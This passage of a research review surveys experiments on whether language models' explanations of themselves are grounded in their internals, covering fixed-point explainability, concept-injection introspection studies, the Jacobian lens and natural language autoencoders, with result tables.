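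A chain can end at a testable claim that turns out to be false. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model's statement that it will not respond to requests that invoke cultural discrimination, and treats such a statement as meaningful only if it predicts what the model does with those requests. The statement is false if the model answers them anyway.

Whether a claim is testable also depends on how precisely the model states it. "It felt right" becomes testable if the model defines the phrase as meaning that it gave 95 a much higher probability than any other answer. Without that kind of definition, the claim may still be true, but a tester can't count it as grounded, so the last grounded claim must come earlier in the chain.

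### Applying an explainer to its own output

La Malfa, Vadillo and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Explainability*, turn the why regress into a test of the algorithms that researchers use to explain neural networks. Let f be the network, e the explainer and x₀ the original input. Each new explanation comes from applying the explainer to the previous one:

x_k = e(x_{k−1}; f)

For an image classifier, the explanation could be the pixels that mattered most to the label. The researchers blank out the other pixels to get a new image x₁, then run the classifier and the explainer on x₁. They repeat this until the explainer returns its input unchanged, which means they have reached a fixed point x*, where e(x*; f) = x*. If each step can only remove pixels, the process must eventually stop, because the image has a finite number of them.

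La Malfa and colleagues also choose a property P, such as "the classifier still gives the correct label", and check it at every step. If P holds at every step up to the fixed point, it will keep holding however many more times they apply the explainer, because further applications change nothing. They call this a certificate. If P fails, they can see at which iteration it failed.

The certificate covers every step, which matters because comparing only the first and last images can miss a failure. In one of their examples, the classifier labelled a picture of clothing correctly at first, mislabelled it after some rounds of explanation, and labelled it correctly again at the fixed point.

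La Malfa and colleagues tested three explainers on VGG16, an image classifier. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output score back through the layers. The images were handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR10).

| Images | Explainer | Share of input left at the end | Label preserved at every step | Average steps |
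|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | LIME | 2% | 15% | 3.3 |
| Digits | SHAP | 13% | 30% | 9.7 |
| Digits | LRP | 99% | 97% | 2.3 |
| Clothing | LIME | 0.3% | 12% | 3.1 |
| Clothing | SHAP | 7% | 22% | 14.9 |
| Clothing | LRP | 67% | 67% | 4.0 |
| Photographs | LIME | 30% | 36% | 7.0 |
| Photographs | SHAP | 13% | 52% | 10.0 |
| Photographs | LRP | 31% | 26% | 5.3 |

LRP's 97% on digits is weak evidence that it found the pixels that mattered, because it left 99% of the image in place and the label was unlikely to change. SHAP's 52% on photographs is stronger evidence, because SHAP removed 87% of the input. La Malfa and colleagues describe LRP and SHAP as more consistent than LIME, but on photographs LRP preserved the label less often than LIME did.

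Some of these failures may come from blanking out pixels, which produces images unlike anything in the training data. For LRP on photographs, the researchers also tried fading the removed pixels, blurring them, or filling them in from an average image of the class. The label stayed the same in 14% to 26% of cases, so none of these methods did better than blanking.

The framework also covers classifiers that explain a decision by pointing to the most similar image in a fixed set of prototypes. If each prototype is then explained in the same way, the chain must reach either a prototype that points to itself or a loop of several, because the set is finite and each prototype always points to the same next one. In a model called ProtoVAE, trained on digits, all 10 prototypes pointed to themselves. Training it with 100 prototypes raised its accuracy from 94.1% to 99.2%, but only 18% of those prototypes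 pointed to themselves.

### A stable explanation that loses the answer

La Malfa and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to apply the same recursion to language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes an activation using a few features from a very large set and rebuilds the activation from those features. Researchers train it to rebuild activations accurately with as few active features as possible, because features learned this way often correspond to something a person can name.

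Here x₀ is an activation from a deeper layer of the model, and x₁ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The researchers fed each reconstruction back into the autoencoder until the set of active features stopped changing. They also patched the reconstructions into the language model to check whether the model still answered correctly. Every run on Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, reached a fixed point.

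| Passes through the autoencoder | Numerical questions | Multiple-choice questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% correct | 97% correct | 26% correct |
| One | 42% | 97% | 7% |
| Two | 31% | 97% | 1% |
| Fixed point | 0% | 93% | 2% |

The text of *Fixed Point Explainability* gives the 93% for numerical questions, but its results table gives it for multiple choice. The numerical questions were as simple as the square root of 16. Reaching the fixed point took about seven passes on average, and by then the correct answer was not among the model's five most likely tokens for any of these questions.

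The multiple-choice answers survived much better, perhaps because the model only had to produce one of four letters. But the active features at the fixed point overlapped by just 0.2% with those from the first pass, so even where the answer survived, the final explanation named almost entirely different features from the first.

In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the first two passes did not reduce accuracy on numerical questions, which was 54% with no autoencoder, 62% after one pass and 61% after two. At the fixed point, after about 29 passes, accuracy was 0% on all three types of question. Anyone who stopped testing after two passes would have concluded that the explanation was stable and preserved the answers.

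A process can converge without preserving anything useful, as a linear autoencoder shows. Each pass multiplies the activation's values in some directions by constant factors. If one factor is 0.9, only about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) of the original value in that direction remains after 50 passes, and it continues towards zero whatever the input was. The process settles because the autoencoder shrinks its input, so its stability is not evidence about the language model. Real sparse autoencoders are not linear, but the results for Llama show that they too can converge while the answer disappears, so a stable ending does not establish that an explanation is grounded.

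These explainers are algorithms that return pixels, prototypes or activations, so applying this conclusion to explanations in words is an inference. La Malfa and colleagues define a fixed point for written explanations but leave its analysis to future work. A written explanation can grow longer at each step or take back an earlier conclusion, so the convergence argument for explainers that only remove pixels doesn't apply. The inference still seems reasonable as a warning. A model that always ends its explanations with the same sentence could be describing its computation or repeating a stock phrase from training.

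### Repeated "why" questions to a language model

There appears to be no good published experiment in which researchers repeatedly ask a language model "why?" about its own answer and check each reply against the model's internals. We therefore don't know how often these chains of answers end in a loop, a testable claim or an untestable one.

In the closest work, *LadderTeam* (2026), the language model asks the questions rather than answering them. It interviews people about software designs and prompts them to explain vague first impressions, such as "Something feels off", while a second model judges each exchange.

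*The Art of Socratic Questioning* (2023) has a model ask itself further questions, but to solve problems rather than to explain its answers. In one problem, a spinning system contracts with no external torque, and the model must say what happens to its angular momentum. The model first asked itself what affects the speed of rotation and answered "Conservation of angular momentum", which was enough to solve the problem, since the angular momentum does not change. When the researchers allowed deeper questioning, the model also asked how speed and angular momentum are related, and answered that they are directly proportional, ignoring the contraction. This answer replaced the earlier, useful one, and the model wrongly concluded that the angular momentum increases.

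This example suggests that in any experiment with repeated "why" questions, later replies may depend more on the earlier explanations than on the original computation, because each reply becomes part of the model's input for the next. A chain of replies could be coherent for this reason alone. Changing the internal state while holding the visible text fixed, as in the test for the sum, would reduce this problem.

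### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

A researcher can compare a model's definition of a concept with how the model uses it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) does this for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not.

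Mancoridis and colleagues start from how we test people. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each example valid (1) or invalid (0), and they call the correct interpretation f*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions, called a keystone set, can therefore rule out every misunderstanding a person is likely to have. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still have an f that differs from f*. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the same name.

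They used definitions as the keystones. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples of the concept, write new ones, and edit others so that they did or did not fit. The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for writing and editing. The classification figure is double the actual error rate, so that guessing would score 1. The models therefore misclassified about 27% of the examples. Adding correctly classified examples to the keystone set made success on further examples only modestly more likely.

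The models also gave inconsistent answers. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. On the same doubled scale, inconsistency was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 may therefore use some concepts fairly consistently, but in a way that doesn't match its definitions. If so, its examples would be a better guide than its definitions to the concepts it uses.

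In an automated version of the test, models wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. This gave a doubled error rate of 0.62, which Mancoridis and colleagues present as a lower bound on misunderstanding. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected that answer when grading it. The method counts this as a failure to understand the concept, although Claude could have miscounted generations.

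The same doubt applies to the rhyming poem. GPT-4o could define the scheme and recognise a bad rhyme, so it may have had the concept but failed to apply it while writing. People also break rules they can state. Still, the experiment shows that a correct definition is weak evidence about what determines the model's use of a word. If GPT-4o had explained that it chose the missing word because it rhymed, the explanation would have been false, however good its definition was.

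More recent models still apply concepts unevenly. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) gave models puzzles in which they had to infer a rule and apply it to ten test cases. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, solved at least one case in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Its average accuracy was between 61% and 66%, depending on the type of concept. If the cases were independent, each with a 63% chance of success, the model would solve all ten only about 1% of the time (0.63¹⁰) and would almost never fail all ten. The actual failures were concentrated in particular puzzles, so they were not just random slips. Because the puzzles don't require definitions, these results show uneven use of a rule rather than a gap between defining it and using it.

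A model's agreement with a definition can also mislead. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions, some of which the researchers had falsified with small changes. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. One false definition said that a standby element takes over when a failure occurs, but omitted that the failure must be "in a primary element". The researchers suggest that the reasoning models overlooked the omission because they had enough knowledge to fill in the missing phrase. In other cases, a model's written reasoning identified the problem, but the model accepted the definition anyway. The researchers add that people would also find such subtle changes hard to spot.

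### Testing a model's description of a new word

A model's definition of an ordinary word may repeat its training text. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, avoid this by teaching a model a word that has no definition anywhere. They added a new token to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, and trained it on requests that ended "Give me a ... answer", with the new word in the gap, paired with replies that all shared one quality, such as being a single sentence long or being wrong. Training changed only the new word's embedding.

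They then asked Gemma what the word meant. For the word that produced wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such answers show "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Gemma had seen only examples of the word's use, never a description of it.

To test a description, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measure whether the model behaves in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is

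score = (x − base) / (training − base)

where x is the measurement with the description in the prompt, base is the model's normal behaviour, and training is the value in the training examples. One of the synonyms that Gemma gave for the single-sentence word was "lack", which seems to have nothing to do with length. Gemma's replies normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8, which gives a score of (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 65%. The same request cut the median length of replies from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

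They tested seven new words in this way, with these results:

| Effect of the new word | New word | Full description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long replies | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short replies | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
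| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

This is one of the clearest cases where a model's description of a concept depends on its internal state. The researchers asked Gemma nearly the same questions with and without the new word. Training changed only the word's embedding, so systematic differences in Gemma's answers about the word after training must come from it.

However, the dependence may be indirect. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote the full descriptions by summarising Gemma's replies to twelve questions, and it could have used the style of those replies as well as their content. If Gemma kept using "like" while describing the word, Gemini could infer the word's effect even if Gemma's account of it was wrong. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with that word. Some of the 83% may therefore reflect the style of Gemma's replies rather than the accuracy of its self-description.

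The synonyms come directly from Gemma, and they did much worse. Many resemble the ordinary word whose embedding was the starting point for training. The "like" word started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short replies started as "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". In these cases Gemma seems to have described what remained of the starting word rather than the effect training gave the new word.

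Some of those synonyms still scored fairly well. "Precise" scored 48% for short replies, but asking for a precise answer might shorten a reply whether or not the new word means anything similar. For single sentences, "text" scored 60% and "record" scored 0%. So a high score shows that a description can produce the behaviour, but not that the model used whatever makes the new word work to find that description. Testing words that Gemma never suggested would show how often an arbitrary word scores as high.

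## Planted internal states: does the report change when the state changes?

Researchers could compare Gemma's description of a new word with the behaviour they had trained into the word's embedding. Concept injection allows the same kind of check on a temporary internal state. Researchers add a known pattern to a model's activations, leave the conversation's text unchanged, and ask the model what it notices. If its reports differ from those it gives without the pattern by more than random sampling would explain, the pattern caused the difference.

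### How concept injection works

The standard version comes from Lindsey, who tried it on nine Claude models. To plant the concept "bread", a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the request "Tell me about bread" and save the activation at one layer, just before the reply begins. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The result is a concept vector, v.
2. Write a prompt explaining that researchers can inject thoughts into the model's activations, and will do so on some trials but not others. The prompt then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
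3. Run the model on this prompt and add the vector to the residual stream, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The injection starts just before the question and continues throughout the reply.
4. Run the same prompt without the injection, and compare how often the model claims to detect a thought.

The clean runs are essential, because a model that always claimed to detect something would be right on every injected trial.

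Lindsey designed the experiments around four criteria. A grounded claim requires accuracy and grounding. Introspection also requires internality (the state does not influence the report through text the model has already written) and metacognitive representation (the model does not translate the state directly into words).

To illustrate the last criterion, suppose researchers push a model's activations towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because the push has made that the most likely next word. The answer is accurate and depends on the planted state, but the model need not have registered that state before it wrote the word. It is harder for a model to answer this way when asked whether it detects an injected thought, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection to the word "yes". Lindsey therefore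 counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before it named the concept. Such successes are indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, which the experiments did not look for directly.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. The production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials with nothing planted. Weak injections often went unnoticed, while strong ones could take over the reply. In one case, a model with "ocean" planted denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors only when they were much larger, and even then in just 9 of 100 trials.

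The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

Another experiment tested claims about intention. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted a "bread" vector in the activations before that word, leaving the text unchanged, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its claim about what it had meant to say therefore depended on its earlier activations. But the planted vector also led the model to make a false claim, since it had not chosen the word in either case.

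### Where grounding stops within one report

When Lindsey planted "constellations", Opus 4.1 replied that it detected an injected thought about constellations and that Orion and the Big Dipper were "appearing vividly in my processing". Lindsey considers only the detection and the name of the concept verified. Text about constellations often mentions Orion, and the experiment doesn't show that the model's activations represented Orion before the model wrote the name.

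Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that a model's report often stops being grounded earlier, right after the model claims to have detected something. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the layer where detection peaked, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Neither claimed a detection in any run without an injection, but Qwen had only 30 such runs and Llama 50.

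When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong answers were more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts. If the models had imperfectly detected the injected concepts, their wrong answers should have resembled those concepts, as "cake" resembles "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald also found two changes that affected naming more than detection. The prompt includes a reply from the model, "Ok.", acknowledging the instructions. When they replaced this reply with the concept word as a visible clue, Qwen's rate of correct names rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but mentioned the concept much less if the injection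 had been in the middle or later layers.

The timing fits this account. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct names took about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. A plausible explanation is that the model detects something odd, then writes a default word unless the continuing injection pushes it towards the correct one. A correct name produced this way is still grounded, because it is accurate and depends on the planted vector, but it does not show that the model had recognised the concept when it wrote "yes".

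Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about the concept than this account might suggest. They injected it only while their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked about it in the next turn, so the model could detect the injection only through its stored activations. Without an explanation of how this works, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they gave the model a document on how stored activations carry information forward, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

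They also gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They measured its success by mutual information, which is how much the prediction Y reduces uncertainty about the injected concept X:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The maximum for nine equally likely concepts is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The model reached 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so 0.61 bits is like narrowing nine concepts to about six, and 1.05 bits is like narrowing them to about four. With the best of 24 prompts, the model reached 1.66 bits, identifying "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identifying "cats" or "bread".

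Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read these predictions from the network's late layers and found that the information declined before the output, so some of what the network represented about the concept never reached its answer. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave traces in the stored activations that make a concept more likely, without the model recognising the concept as injected. Choosing a concept from a list is also easier than naming one unaided.

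The document did not have the same effect in every model. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered accuracy at detecting injections from 75.2% to 37.9%. Even in the original Qwen, accuracy was highest, at 84%, when meaningless filler text preceded a vaguely worded question. A model's denial under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it could not report the state under another.

These results suggest that when a model rarely claims a detection in clean runs, "I notice something" is fairly good evidence of a change. The name it gives the concept deserves less trust, especially if the model often gives that name by default. "Apple" from Qwen is very weak evidence of the injected concept, while a word that the model seldom guesses, such as "dirigibles", is more informative.

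### How a change becomes a report

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection through Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. Like attribution graphs, their analysis used transcoders, which are separately trained substitutes for parts of the network. They calculated how strongly each feature pushes the next token towards "Yes" or "No", and examined the 200 that pushed hardest towards "No".

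Macar and colleagues call these "gate features". Many are most active when there is no injection, and weaken as the researchers add or subtract more of a concept vector. When they reset the gate features to their clean-run values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the values from injected runs into clean ones, the model claimed to detect an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

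The injection suppresses the gates through "evidence carriers", features concentrated in the layers just after the injection. Each responds to changes in a particular direction. For "granite", one carrier is a feature for geological terms, and others respond to interjections and informal transitions. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small group has much effect alone, but resetting all of them roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. So the model answers "No" by default, and "Yes" when enough evidence accumulates to suppress that default.

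Naming the concept depends much less on the gates than detecting it does. When Macar and colleagues began the reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model completed it with the right concept 57.7% of the time. This fell to 46.2% when they reset the gates. The result supports the separation between detection and naming that Lederman and Mahowald found in behaviour.

The base version of Gemma, trained only to predict text, reported a detection in 42.3% of clean runs and about 40% of injected ones, so its reports didn't indicate whether a state had been injected. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Its reports became informative only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

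The same training may also suppress accurate reports. Removing the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false detections also rose, from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts outside its training set, with no false detections. Macar and colleagues think this vector mainly makes the model more assertive in reporting what it already registers.

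*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, by Jiahong Zou and colleagues, questions this work because transcoders only approximate the network and the experiments rely on another language model to judge free-form replies. Zou and colleagues therefore study the network's own attention heads, on a task with exact answers. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers add a concept vector at one of these positions or leave all ten unchanged, and the model must answer with the label of the altered position or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't base its answer on anything it has already written.

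Two groups of attention heads affected the models' reports. Each model has 32 gate heads in its middle layers, which affect whether it reports a change. Copying their outputs from an injected run into a clean run produced more position reports, and the reverse produced more answers of "none". Each model also has one or two router heads in a later layer, which affect which position it reports. These heads attend to the token just after the altered one, and redirecting their attention often changed the answer.

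Zou and colleagues also started from a clean run and copied in the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The last two columns show how often the model named each position.

| Model | Correct position, injected runs | Correct "none", clean runs | Named the gate heads' position | Named the router heads' position |
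|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% | 2.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% | 4.9% | 40.1% |

All three models did much better than the 10% expected from guessing randomly among the ten positions. Results varied widely around the averages, however. When the labels were digits in random order, LLaMA answered "none" in only 13% of clean runs. Zou and colleagues also tested only concepts from the 300 that had worked best in earlier trials, so the rates would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random.

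Their results help explain why models report some concepts more reliably than others. Injecting a concept that models located well changed the information available to the gate heads only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as injecting one they located poorly. But the heads' queries, which determine what the heads attend to, responded to that change 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. A large state can therefore go unreported because the heads that influence the report are poorly aligned with it.

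Macar and colleagues had found that removing whole attention layers hardly affected detection. The difference may come from the tasks, since the ten-position task requires moving information from an earlier token to the answer, which only attention heads can do.

### Does an injection just make the model say "yes"?

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" in general. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post on replications in open models, describes injections that raised the score for "yes" even on questions such as whether the Earth is flat. Lindsey tested for this in Opus 4.1 by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

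Control questions can miss such a shift if their answers are too obvious. Suppose an injection raises the network's raw score for "yes" by 2 relative to its raw score for "no". If the "yes" score starts 1 below the "no" score, the probability of "yes" rises from 27% to 73%. If it starts 8 below, the probability rises from 0.03% to 0.25%, a change too small to notice in a few hundred trials. The comparison is fair only if the control question starts with a similar gap between the two scores.

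Lederman and Mahowald used closer controls, asking Qwen whether researchers had injected a thought into another model and whether it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, Qwen answered yes about the other model as often as about itself, so its apparent introspection there was probably a bias caused by the prompt's wording. At other layers, it answered yes clearly more often about itself. Even at one of these layers, with a strong injection, it answered yes to the question about hands 29% of the time.

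If injected concepts triggered detection only by pushing the model towards "yes" along a single direction, injecting the opposite vector would push it towards "no". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both injections triggered a detection, which a single direction cannot explain. Removing the features that pushed hardest towards "yes" also had little effect on detection.

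The ten-position task is the strongest evidence that a general shift does not fully explain the reports. Such a shift could make a model name a position more often, but it would not make the model more likely to name the correct one. According to Zou and colleagues, earlier work also found that a general shift explained part of the success on yes-or-no questions but not the ability to tell which of ten sentences contained the injection.

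### Does the model detect an injection or just something unusual?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues test this with a third kind of trial, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept but the researchers don't change its activations. When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could choose only between an injection and no injection, they often reported an injection on these trials. When they could also choose a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and usually chose the injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

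Experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues support the same conclusion. In some prompts, they falsely told Qwen that someone had retrained its weights towards a concept. Qwen detected the injection into its activations about as well as when they described it correctly. So the models' claims about what researchers did to them seem to come from the prompt.

Singh and colleagues also want evidence of a process that monitors the model's task-related representations and that researchers can separate from them. Accurate reports cannot provide this evidence, because a simple rule could produce the same reports. For example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size might detect injections well, but it would not represent its own state as a state.

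Zou and colleagues reply that, by Lindsey's criteria, detecting an unusual internal change is introspection if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change. They also put the concept words themselves into the ten positions, without any injection, and the models did poorly at picking them out, so the models were not just looking for an odd word in the text.

Much of this dispute is about what "introspection" should mean. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose another condition, that the process must give more reliable information about the internal state than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) treats such criticisms as a reason to look for evidence of mechanism, because accurate answers alone often don't establish introspection.

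The results largely agree on the narrower question of whether a claim is grounded. The claim "something is unusual at position 6" can be grounded, but in the models that Singh and colleagues tested, "someone altered my activations" is not.

Concept injection does avoid another problem, which Singh and colleagues found in a related kind of test. In that test, researchers compute labels from a model's activations and ask the model to predict them for new texts. Classifiers that saw only the input embeddings did as well as the models, so the models may not have used their internal states. In concept injection, the text is the same with and without the injection, so the model can't use it to tell the two conditions apart.

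### Which internal states can a model put into words?

Lindsey acknowledges that injection puts a model in an unnatural situation, and that it is unclear how the results apply to ordinary use. Martorell and Bianchi found that models' ratings of their own happiness barely followed the probe scores, which is a reason for caution. But researchers can also study states that a model produces itself.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, does this with a tool called the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either now or later in the text. For layer ℓ, it uses the matrix

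J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at position t affects the final layer at the same or a later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 prompts, which removes most of what is specific to one context. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix that the network uses to turn its last layer into word scores, gives a ranked list of words:

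lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". The model had chosen the first sport itself, so its report of that choice depended on a state that the researchers had not planted.

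Gurnee and colleagues define an activation's J-space component as the part that a few of these word directions can express. They split ordinary concept vectors, made the same way as Lindsey's, into this component and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance. They then used each part, at equal strength, to swap one concept for another, and counted a swap as successful if the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers.

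| Part used for the swap | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pure word directions from the lens | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The remainder's success rate fell to zero when it was prevented from affecting the J-space in later layers. Similarly, in the injected-thought test, the J-space component produced many correct reports and the remainder produced few.

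This is partly expected, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. It is more surprising that the remainder, over 90% of the vector, has so little effect. A probe trained on whole activations could therefore detect a concept mainly from the part that the model cannot easily report. However, the basic form of the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the network.

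The lens may also help to explain wrong guesses. Gurnee and colleagues began Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought, although they had not injected one. The model's most likely guess was "elephant", which the lens already showed while the model was reading the question. When they injected the direction for another word, such as "lightning", into the user's turn, the model usually named that word instead. "Elephant" may therefore reflect something in the model's activations, even though the claim that someone injected it is false.

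A model can also use information that is not in this reportable form. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. They put a question before the passage, so the question could influence how the model processed the text. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked for the part of speech, the label appeared at three positions in the same passage. A user who asks "why that word?" afterwards can't influence that earlier processing. The model has to work out the label from what it stored or from the visible words, and it could give a correct grammatical reason without using the representation that guided its choice.

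## Activations translated into text: which claims hold up?

The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of single words, which a person still has to interpret. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, in which they trained a copy of a language model to take one activation and describe it in whole paragraphs of English. If these descriptions were reliable, an overseer could compare them with what the model says about itself. But the descriptions also come from a language model, and they can be fluent but wrong, just like the model's explanations of itself.

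### How a natural language autoencoder works

Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation and then rebuilds it from the description, but here the description is English text. An NLA consists of two altered copies of the model under study:

- The activation verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
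- The activation reconstructor reads the explanation and tries to output the original activation.

The researchers train both to reduce the reconstruction error:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the explanation, and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards explanations that lead to smaller errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

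FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions gave 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

Training that began with plain copies of the model was unstable, and the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages that broke off partway and summarised what a model would need in order to predict the next words. They paired each summary with the activation from the end of its passage. This warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

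The verbaliser first learns to write what Claude Opus 4.5 would guess from the text alone, without access to the activations. The loss then rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor, even if it is false or unreadable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and base their case for the explanations on separate tests.

### Editing an explanation to change the answer

One test uses a rhyming couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 completed it with a line about "a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbaliser's explanation mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending.

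The researchers rewrote this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other to get a direction Δ, and added it to the activation at the line break:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's behavior, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

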